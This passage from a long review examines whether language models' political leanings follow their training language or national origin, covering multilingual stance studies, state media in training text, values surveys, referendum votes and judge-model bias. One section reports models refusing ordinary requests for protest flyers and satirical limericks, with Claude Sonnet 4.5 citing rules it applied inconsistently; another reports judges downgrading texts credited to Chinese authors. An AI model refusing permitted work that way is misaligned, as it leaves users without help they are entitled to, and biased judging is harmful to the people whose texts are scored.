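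The shares also depend on the choice of questions. On the dollar and BRICS, Chinese and American models differed by only 0.14, and both groups leaned towards China by about a point. On Taiwan they differed by 1.50. Origin would therefore seem to matter a great deal in a study of territorial disputes and hardly at all in one of economics alone.

Nearly every developer in the study supplied a single model, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of a model's size or training method. They treat the origin result as an association. The language result is more reliable because the study compares each model with itself across languages.

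### Writing tasks in English and Chinese

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked models to write about political issues, a more common use of chatbots than choosing between "agree" and "strongly agree". They grouped 13,374 news articles by subject and picked 60 issues: 30 about China covered by American outlets, and 30 about the United States covered by Chinese outlets. They inserted each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. With three ways of framing each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

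Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every text on a five-step scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate label for refusals. The researchers had tested six candidate judges against 500 human-labelled texts, and Gemini did best. Its verdicts describe the position a text takes.

The table adds together the shares of texts that were mostly or entirely critical of the issue.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | U.S. issues, in English | U.S. issues, in Chinese |
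|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

The China columns are some of the best evidence for the language view. DeepSeek was about as critical as GPT-4o-mini in English, and both were critical about half as often in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's texts on Xi Jinping's approach to governance were mostly neutral in English but most often supportive in Chinese.

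In the U.S. columns, by contrast, switching to Chinese made the two Chinese models much more critical but had little effect on the American ones. In these results, the effect of language depends on who built the model, whereas Guey and colleagues found that the two effects add together. The U.S. columns are harder to interpret, though, because the list includes subjects such as cooperation between China and Russia, where a favourable text is hardly praise for the United States.

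To compare the two factors directly, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. If p and q are the shares of texts with each label under two conditions, and m is the average of the two, then:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The result is 0 when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. The average divergence was 0.0663 when the language changed and the models' origin stayed the same, and 0.0559 when the origin changed and the language stayed the same. The language effect was therefore about 19% larger, a statistically significant but modest difference.

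Language had more influence than origin on most China-related issues but less on several American ones, including economic policy and U.S. influence in Latin America. Because their study included only two models from each country, Lim and Röttger call their findings on origin descriptive.

### State media in the training text

These studies show that answers change with language, but not why. One explanation is that governments shape much of the text from which models learn. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*.

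They first looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, by comparing its Chinese documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Over 3.1 million of the documents shared long passages with these articles. That is 1.64% of the Chinese portion, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Known government or news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

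Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested commercial models for memorised phrases. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. Messing, a co-author, has since reported that newer models complete substantially more of them.

The third study tested causation. The team took Llama 2, an American model trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of text: government-scripted articles, unscripted articles on similar subjects from the state-controlled press, and ordinary Chinese web pages. All three versions then had the same post-training in English. The team used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model.

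After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time when the prompt was in Chinese. The other two collections also made its answers more favourable, but less so, which shows that the scripted articles had a stronger effect than Chinese text in general. Because the versions differed only in their training documents, those documents must have caused the differences. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese.

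The experiment shows that training on state media can produce a lean, but not how much it contributes to the lean in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material better. A company mixes such articles into far more text and then does much more post-training. The experiment did produce similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

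Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. For questions about China, the assistants found the Chinese answer more favourable to the country 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, about what chance would produce. When a model made the comparisons, Chinese prompts produced the more favourable answer 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

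The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. But the finding makes it less likely that the Chinese result is peculiar to the Chinese language.

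English isn't a neutral baseline either. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state-media articles, found that outlets whose governments control their editorial line supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

### American models and foreign rulers

Training text could also help explain why some American models hesitate to criticise foreign governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek. In March 2026 it asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and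 the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so neither the prompt's language nor the law in the user's location can explain the gap.

The average hides large differences between models, and a model's nationality was a poor guide to whether it would refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the first group and none of the second. GPT-5.2 refused about the same share of both, and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, refused 35% and 7%, much like some of the American models.

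Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified some refusals with rules that it did not apply consistently. It declined every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it couldn't criticise "any other political leader" either, but it produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. It also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan protects political speech, so a restrictive local law cannot be the reason. The model may have learned to treat the whole subject as sensitive.

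These refusals are not good evidence of sympathy for the rulers. Llama 4 Maverick declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi, but when the Board asked whether to support the authorities in restrictive places, it always answered no, usually citing human rights. As a judge, it might well prefer an essay criticising Xi even though it wouldn't write the flyer. Across all the models, answers were less likely to recommend joining protests against restrictive governments, often because of the danger to protesters.

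The Oversight Board does not determine what caused the pattern, which could come from training text, safety training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a simple national-origin explanation than for the language view.

### Judges in different languages

All these results concern what models write. There is also evidence that language affects judging, although it comes from questions with correct answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which judges gave lower scores to answers in languages with less training text. In its own study, seven judge models chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in English and 14 other languages, translated by professionals.

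When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages, and least accurate in the African languages Swahili and Yoruba. The gap between English and other languages was small in mathematics and engineering but larger in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Political questions are probably more like these subjects, though the study didn't include contested questions.

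The researchers then made the judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. They measured the preference for English as a difference in accuracy:

$$\text{preference for English} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{English answer correct}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{other answer correct}}$$

If a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct answer is in English but only 60% of the time when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 20 points. A judge that evaluated only the content would score 0. Most judges preferred the English answer when the question was in English, but they differed when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model built for multilingual judging, usually favoured the other language.

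Judges may favor some languages because text in those languages is more familiar to them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and judges tend to prefer text with low perplexity. Zhou and colleagues found only a weak relationship between perplexity and preference, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. The judges' preferences still varied with language when the difference in perplexity was the same.

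For most judges, the language of the answers also mattered more than the language of the question. Developers often write grading instructions in English, but this finding suggests that English instructions won't make a judge treat Chinese answers as it treats English ones. The studies of stance make it plausible that a judge also becomes more favourable to Beijing when it reads Chinese, though a preference for English answers could work against this when the judge compares texts in two languages. To test this directly, a judge could compare the same two answers about Taiwan twice, once with both in English and once with both in Chinese.

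### Differences that language does not explain

The strongest objection to the language view comes from a smaller comparison by Waight and colleagues, which found that DeepSeek-R1's Chinese-language answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts. The prompts were in the same language, so something about the models themselves must account for the difference.

The same pattern appears less starkly in refusals, which depended more on a model's origin than on the prompt's language in Pan and Xu's study. A rule that makes a company block a topic can affect its model's answers in every language.

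Proponents of the language view could attribute some of the gap to training text, since DeepSeek and OpenAI surely train on different collections. But that would weaken the contrast with nationality, because training text would then be one of the ways a model's origin affects its verdicts. The difference that Bladon and Bent found between Qwen's base and chat versions also suggests that pretraining text does not account for everything.

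The two views differ most clearly over an American model working in Chinese. Such a model leans towards Beijing more than it does in English, and there is no sign that its developer intended this. The language view is plainly right here, and someone who picks an American judge to avoid Chinese state influence may still get some of it. But the same model usually leans less towards Beijing than a Chinese model does in Chinese, so the choice of developer still matters.

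Developers can also change the training text, but this is harder in languages that have little of it. A company could discard a great deal of state media in English or Chinese and still have plenty of text left. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all Uyghur web data. A developer building a judge that reads Uyghur would have to keep that material or shrink an already small supply of text.

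## The view that models from all countries share most of their values

Most of the questions in the last two sections dealt with governments, borders and foreign leaders, where national differences are least surprising. Chinese and American models may differ much less on divorce, the death penalty or the minimum wage. According to the shared-values view, a model's origin affects its answers on a few topics that matter to its government. On everything else, models resemble one another more than they resemble the people of their home countries. Germani and Spitale found high agreement among models judging texts of unstated authorship, which fits this view. If this view is right, replacing a Chinese judge with an American one would change verdicts on topics such as Taiwan but few others, and it would not remove any leaning the two judges share.

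### Models compared with people in China and the United States

Testing this view requires survey answers from people as well as models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about values such as care, loyalty and purity. The other consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever be justified. The researchers already had answers to the first questionnaire from about 500 people in each country, and to the second from more than 2,300 in each.

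They wanted to compare priorities, not how freely each respondent gave high ratings. They therefore rescaled each respondent's ratings to average zero and calculated the cosine similarity between each person and each model:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

Here h and m are the person's and the model's rescaled ratings of item i. After this rescaling, the formula equals the correlation r, so a model can get a perfect score for matching a person while being much more permissive than that person.

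All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to American participants was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese participants, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers detected an effect of the developer's country only when they also assigned the models a nationality. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, brought its answers slightly closer to those of Chinese participants.

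A few subjects accounted for most of the pattern. The models and the American participants gave higher ratings to statements about caring for others than the Chinese participants did. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

These results are strong evidence about personal morality but weaker evidence about politics. The World Values Survey lacks Chinese answers to some questions about political regimes and security, and the researchers used only the items on personal conduct. They therefore left out subjects on which the differences should be largest if the national-origin view is right. "Chinese values" is also a loose label, because the average Chinese answers on the moral questionnaire were slightly closer to individual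 Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

Language may still matter more than the choice of model. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers clustered more by language than by model. This is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' results, because changing the language can shift answers more than changing the model does, without bringing any model close to Chinese public opinion.

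### The Economist and Washington Post tests

According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models in June 2026 and placed them on the survey's "cultural map". One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance of minorities and concern for the environment. All but one of the models fell in the self-expression half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further toward self-expression than Sweden, and no model reflected the values typical of Latin America or Africa.

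The Chinese models mostly gave progressive answers on abortion, same-sex marriage and American gun control, although DeepSeek V3.2 was notably conservative. On Taiwan, however, they often reflected the Chinese government's position. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported the same contrast and added that some Chinese models avoid or limit answers about Tiananmen Square.

However, the investor Tunguz, who examined The Economist's chart on his blog, was struck by how far apart the models were. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were "near-twins", while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis. A difference this large within one company is hard to attribute to nationality. But the chart reduces a long questionnaire to two numbers, so even near-twins may disagree on particular questions.

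In the Washington Post's test, also from June 2026, six chatbots answered questions on American political issues such as taxes, healthcare and the death penalty. The Post recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. The figures were 50% for Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

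DeepSeek's model was thus closer to OpenAI's than any other American model was. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, although most Americans support it and the Chinese participants in the study by Haslett and colleagues considered it highly justifiable.

But the test may exaggerate how partisan the models are. It limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for both sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong essay, got similar results for GPT-5.5 under the same limit but disputes the Post's conclusion. The Decoder also questions the labels, since some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. Such questions may not be contested, so a one-sided answer to them isn't necessarily partisan.

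Other methods give quite different results. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who rated the slant of models' answers perceived OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, but on average could not distinguish DeepSeek's from neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, much of which presumably has nothing to do with politics, so it doesn't contradict the Post's 80%.

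### How much Chinese models differ on China

If national differences affect only a few topics, China should be the clearest of them. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The questions covered facts, opinions and judgments about what ought to happen. The models answered in their own words in English, Russian, Spanish, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese.

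Ozerov counts an answer as leaning pro-China if it agrees with official positions and narratives, describes the Chinese government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or supports government authority on a question of values. Scores run from −1 to +1, with mixed answers at 0. Readers can choose whether a refusal counts as 0, +1 or not at all. The definition is broad and explicitly adopts one side's perspective. An answer that defended government authority in general could count as pro-China even if many people outside China would agree with it.

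The main chart lists 25 models, apparently from most to least pro-China. DeepSeek R1 is listed first, Qwen3.8 Max second and xAI's Grok 4.7 last. Chinese models take the first six places, but the other four Chinese models are mixed in with foreign ones. The South Korean model Solar Pro 4 is seventh, and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro is fourteenth, just below Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The order doesn't show how large the differences are. Although DeepSeek R1 is apparently the most pro-China model on this chart, it was almost indistinguishable from GPT-4o on The Economist's map of general values.

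Individual answers varied too. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes, citing extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and many of their answers endorsed official positions instead. The refusal rates Pan and Xu reported come from older models and may therefore be a poor guide to how current models express a political lean.

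Most models, Chinese and American, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but language made a much larger difference for the Chinese models. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced its pro-China lean. The lean also typically fell when Ozerov ran Chinese models inside coding-agent software. Some versions of Qwen that other developers had retrained leaned less towards China, though the original lean sometimes reappeared.

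Requiring a yes or no sometimes changed Ozerov's results substantially, and models more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. Ozerov also tested "decision models", which make quick choices for tasks such as classification. They assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions. Judges also usually have to give a short, fixed response, so their leanings may differ from those in a model's free-form answers.

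Ozerov's questions all concerned China, so they cannot show whether the models agree on other subjects. Some evidence suggests that the differences extend further. CEIAS found that when asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in another country, some Chinese models recited China's official positions, sometimes without mentioning the other country. In routine tasks, Ozerov also found official PRC terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, including in output from OpenAI's latest image model. The "few topics" may therefore be hard to separate from the rest.

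### Why models might converge

One possible cause is shared training text. About half the text on the web is in English, according to an estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite, and companies in every country need as much text as they can get. Training text can change a model's leanings, as Waight and colleagues showed when they produced a pro-government lean by adding Chinese state media. Talkie, the exception on The Economist's map, also fits this explanation. It was trained on texts published before 1931, and its answers were more conservative and less secular than the other models'. But neither case shows that English web text makes Chinese models resemble American ones. To test this directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of English and Chinese text and compare their values.

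Models may also share values because developers train them on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models, and users have reported that DeepSeek's model sometimes identifies itself as GPT-4. The Decoder suggests a similar reason for Grok's left-leaning answers. These are conjectures, because the companies keep their training data secret. Even if distillation spread a value from one model to another, it would not explain why the first model had it, as Haslett and colleagues point out.

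Models may also converge because their developers use similar post-training. Haslett and colleagues speculate that harmlessness training plays a part, since many developers use it and avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire calls care, the quality that most distinguished the models from the Chinese participants. The evidence that post-training affects political answers in general is firmer. Research summarised in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that base models started near the political centre and moved left after developers trained them to follow instructions. No study described here isolates harmlessness training as the cause.

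*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* favours post-training over pretraining as the main explanation, partly because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to the same questions in German. But models that learned from much of the same web text would also give similar answers, which weakens the argument. Post-training can also make models' views diverge. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, it moved Western models against China and most of the Chinese models in its favour.

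### Questionnaires and real votes

Nearly all the evidence for convergence comes from questionnaires, but a model's answers to general questions may not predict its choices in concrete cases. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* tested whether they do in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year.

The study first gave 66 models from five countries a Swiss election questionnaire, with questions such as whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. It compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models clustered slightly left of centre, and the developer's country did not predict a model's position (p = 0.872). To measure agreement, the study converted "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no" to 100, 75, 25 and 0, and then calculated:

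$$\text{agreement} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference}}{100^2}\right)$$

This measure is lenient towards small differences, counting "yes" and "rather yes" as almost 94% agreement. Even so, the leading models from 19 families, made by competing companies, agreed with one another more than politicians within the same party did, at 92.3% compared with 88.6%.

The researcher then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 proposals from real referenda held between 2021 and 2026. In the main test, the models saw the government's short summary of each proposal. Gemini refused almost every question, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party. In the referenda, they agreed with the Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did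 not predict which side it would favour in the referenda (rank correlation ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55).

This is a serious objection to treating questionnaire answers as a model's politics, but the correlation is weak evidence. It rests on eight models whose questionnaire answers were so similar that they could predict little. The shift towards the Centre is more convincing, although it need not mean the models became more right-wing. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that tends to reject specific new laws will agree with them less. Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

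The political centre also differs by country. Karlgren (2026) reports in *Forskare* that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden placed five of six models in the middle and one far from it. A model that gives mostly left-leaning answers by American standards could look moderate in Sweden.

The models differed more on the referenda than on the questionnaire, but not by nationality. Reading the proposals in German, DeepSeek voted yes on 54% and Qwen on 45%, close to Claude's 50% and GPT-5.4's 48%. The highest and lowest figures both came from American models, Llama (65%) and Grok (6%). The study included only two Chinese models, so it could easily have missed a modest national difference, and voting on Swiss laws gave the models little opportunity to defend the Chinese or American government.

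## Do evaluators from different countries give different verdicts?

A model's questionnaire answers show which positions it takes when asked for its own view, but a judge evaluates texts that others wrote. Two models might answer the World Values Survey almost identically and still rank the same two essays about Taiwan in opposite orders.

The cleanest test would be to show several judge models from each country the same pairs of opposed political answers, with the authors hidden and each pair shown in both orders, and ask which answer is better. None of the main studies does all of this. Germani and Spitale had American, Chinese and French models rate political statements. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* made models choose between rival national accounts of history. Lee and colleagues had American and Chinese models rate the same images, which leaves out politics but allows the models' ratings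 to be compared with those of people from both countries.

### Ratings of unsigned statements

Germani and Spitale first asked four models to write a paragraph giving "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, including mask rules, nutrition, media freedom and the war in Gaza. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 2 from the United States, DeepSeek Reasoner from China and Mistral Large from France. Each model wrote 50 paragraphs per topic, for a total of 4,800 statements.

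The same four models then acted as judges. Each rated every statement, including its own, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and added a short explanation. It rated each statement once under each of ten descriptions of the author: no author, "a person", a person from the United States, France or China, an unnamed language model, and each of the four models with its country. This produced 192,000 ratings. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

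"Agreement" in this study means how far a judge endorses a text, not how often two judges match. Judges from three countries evaluated one another's political writing. When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer, and around 95% for most. "There is no LLM war of ideologies," Spitale concludes in the AlphaGalileo press release *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*.

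The ratings don't quite support that. The researchers asked the models only for the position they considered right, so the judges seldom had anything to reject. A judge that tends to agree with whatever it reads would also score about 95%. Judges with the same high average can also rank answers differently. Suppose an American judge gives answer A 0.96 and answer B 0.94, while a Chinese judge gives A 0.94 and B 0.96. Both average 0.95, but they would choose different winners, and a developer who trains on ranks would reward different answers depending on the judge.

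The judges disagreed most about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek gave its own statements on the subject an average of 91.7%, Mistral's 86.6%, o3-mini's 82.9% and Grok's 56.3%. Each average covers 50 statements, and the difference between o3-mini's and Grok's averages was not statistically significant. DeepSeek gave 50% to one Grok statement supporting independence, explaining that Taiwan runs its own affairs but that its status is contested.

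Germani and Spitale argue that DeepSeek takes positions on Taiwan that diverge from Chinese policy. DeepSeek's ratings of Grok's statements only partly fit that claim. If it were committed to Beijing's line, it would presumably have rated them well below 56%, but if it were indifferent to that line, it would have had little reason to single them out. Chang and colleagues found no significant difference between how favourably DeepSeek and Grok rated Taiwan as a place, but a favourable view of Taiwan in general doesn't settle the matter, and the study tested different versions of the models.

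Grok's statements on healthcare systems also scored below the others, at 88.5% from o3-mini and 86% from DeepSeek. The cause was probably the statements themselves rather than national origin, because Grok also rated its own healthcare statements lower than any other model's.

### How an average hides contested verdicts

Contested items are usually a small part of what a judge sees, so an overall agreement rate can look excellent while the judges disagree about most of them. Suppose an American and a Chinese judge each pick the better answer in 1,000 comparisons. Ordinary requests, such as summaries and recipes, make up 970 of them, and the other 30 concern contested political questions. The judges agree on 98% of the ordinary comparisons and 40% of the contested ones:

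$$\text{overall agreement} = \frac{0.98 \times 970 + 0.40 \times 30}{1000} = \frac{950.6 + 12}{1000} \approx 96.3\%$$

The judges chose opposite winners in 18 of the 30 contested comparisons, but a developer who saw only the 96.3% overall agreement could reasonably treat the judges as interchangeable. Overall agreement would still have been 95.1% if they had disagreed on all 30.

These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to the Zurich data. Grok's 50 statements on Taiwan are about 1% of the 4,800 that DeepSeek rated. If DeepSeek's other ratings averaged 95%, its 56% for the Taiwan statements would lower the overall average only to 94.6%.

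Guey and colleagues used American and Chinese judge models to label free-text answers, and the two matched on 97.9% of them. This high agreement can mislead, because the labels recorded which side each answer took, not which answer was better.

### When the judge believes the author is Chinese

The Zurich results changed considerably when the prompt attributed the statements to an author. All four judges gave lower ratings on average when the author was "a person from China" than when no author was given. DeepSeek's ratings fell most, by 6.2 percentage points.

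The effect was strongest for politics and international relations, the topic group covering Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza. DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24.4 points in this group and Grok's by 14.2. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and o3-mini's by 2.6. Grok and o3-mini, both American, therefore differed more from each other than o3-mini did from Mistral, which is French. Each of the study's eight topic groups has the same number of statements, so this group accounts for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall of 6.2 points (24.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.1).

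Some individual ratings fell sharply. DeepSeek gave 95% to a strongly pro-Ukrainian statement it had written when the statement was attributed to "a person". It gave the same text 15% when it was attributed to "a person from China", explaining that the statement departed from China's official neutrality. The rating for a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20% for a similar reason.

The judges sometimes treated American authors the same way. Grok gave 95% to a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare, then 0% when the prompt credited it to "a person from the USA". Its explanation was that the proposal didn't match the American healthcare system. The judges as a whole rated healthcare statements lower when the prompt credited them to an American.

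### Prejudice or expectation

Germani and Spitale call the main result an "anti-Chinese bias". They think the judge model associates authors with their government's position and gives a text a lower score when it departs from that position. They don't attribute the result to hostility toward Chinese people, which would lower Chinese authors' scores whatever they wrote.

The pattern across topics mostly favours the expectation reading. When texts were attributed to a Chinese author, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine, rose by 1.2 on Gaza, and did not visibly change on environmental topics. DeepSeek also penalised texts that were not attributed to a Chinese person. When the researchers told it that it had written one of Grok's pro-independence statements, it rated the statement 0% and cited the One-China policy.

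Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, supports a similar reading with a better-controlled experiment, though it tested political organisations rather than nationalities. Loi gave models the same texts attributed to different authors, each in a separate request. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about American AI policy, one based on national security and one on civil rights. The supposed authors were CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, and the College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

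| Argument | Credited to CODEPINK | Credited to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If the model had a fixed dislike of CODEPINK, its name would have lowered both ratings by the same amount. The test for this subtracts one gap from the other:

$$(0.359 - 0.639) - (0.742 - 0.721) = -0.280 - 0.021 = -0.301$$

A fixed dislike of one author would give 0, as would a simple difference in quality between the two texts. The result was −0.301, so the effect of the author depended on the argument. The security argument scored 28 points lower under CODEPINK's name than under the College Republicans', but the civil-rights argument scored no lower.

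Loi's evidence supports expected position as an explanation but doesn't isolate it as the cause, because the study didn't vary an author's credibility, expertise and expected position separately. Two of the six systems, GPT-4o and an evaluator called Jev, showed only small effects on every pair. An unexpected author can also help an argument. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4's rating of a case for loosening Germany's limit on public borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending that limit. The model's stated reason was that the economic problems must be severe to change his mind.

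*Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and language models to rate the logic of comments labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. The labels made no significant difference to the models' ratings, but people rated faulty arguments as more logical under two of the three labels that mentioned a human. Germani and Spitale also found that crediting a text to a language model changed average ratings by less than one point. The labels "human" and "AI" don't imply a position on Taiwan the way "a person from China" might.

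Expectation doesn't explain everything. Outside politics and international relations, DeepSeek's ratings of supposedly Chinese authors still fell by an average of about 3.6 points, including in public health, where the texts less clearly contradicted an official view. DeepSeek may also apply a general penalty to authors identified as Chinese. Post-training is another possible cause. DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning showed a conflict between assessing an argument's quality and following the Chinese government's perspective, so the word "China" may have triggered a learned rule about sensitive subjects.

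A Chinese citizen's argument for Taiwan's independence gets 0% whatever the cause. The expectation reading may even be more troubling, since it implies that a judge penalises people specifically for disagreeing with their government. Developers of AI feedback can avoid most of this effect by leaving the author's identity out of the prompt. The effect is more dangerous in essay marking or content moderation, where the text may include a name or nationality.

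The four models all date from late 2024 to early 2025, and only one was Chinese. The study can show that DeepSeek Reasoner judged Taiwan differently, but a second Chinese judge might not have.

### Choosing between national accounts of history

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* has a design closer to the pairwise comparisons that developers use. The researchers collected 109 historical events, each with a neutral description and the viewpoints of two of four countries: the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. They asked four models which account was correct, repeating each question three times. They did not label the accounts by country, and they let the models answer that both were wrong or both equally right.

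Each model gave 42 answers about the 14 events involving the United States and China. The last column gives the share of answers in which the model chose the Chinese account when the researchers told it to answer as "a Chinese patriot".

| Model (origin) | American account | Chinese account | Both wrong | Both right | Chinese account, as "patriot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
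| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 28.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 38.1% | 92.9% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 100.0% |

Without the patriot instruction, a model's national origin predicted almost nothing about its verdicts. The Chinese model chose the American account 13 times, compared with 12 for one of the American models. The Russian model's preferences resembled those of GPT-4o-mini, and it preferred American accounts to Soviet ones 64% of the time. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama would have changed the verdicts far more than replacing Llama with Qwen.

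The overall preference for American accounts could reflect a lean the models share or differences in the quality of the accounts. Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini drafted some of the accounts, and the researchers checked and revised the drafts. A badly written Chinese account would make every model less likely to choose it, but it would not explain the differences between models, since they all judged the same pairs.

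A pattern by origin does appear when the prompt names the country each account represents. GPT-4o-mini then chose the American account in 71.4% of answers and Llama in 38.1%, while Qwen did so in 23.8% and GigaChat in 14.3%. Qwen and GigaChat mostly moved to "both right", which each chose 61.9% of the time, rather than to China's side. With only four models, the two American ones would take the top two places by chance in one case out of six.

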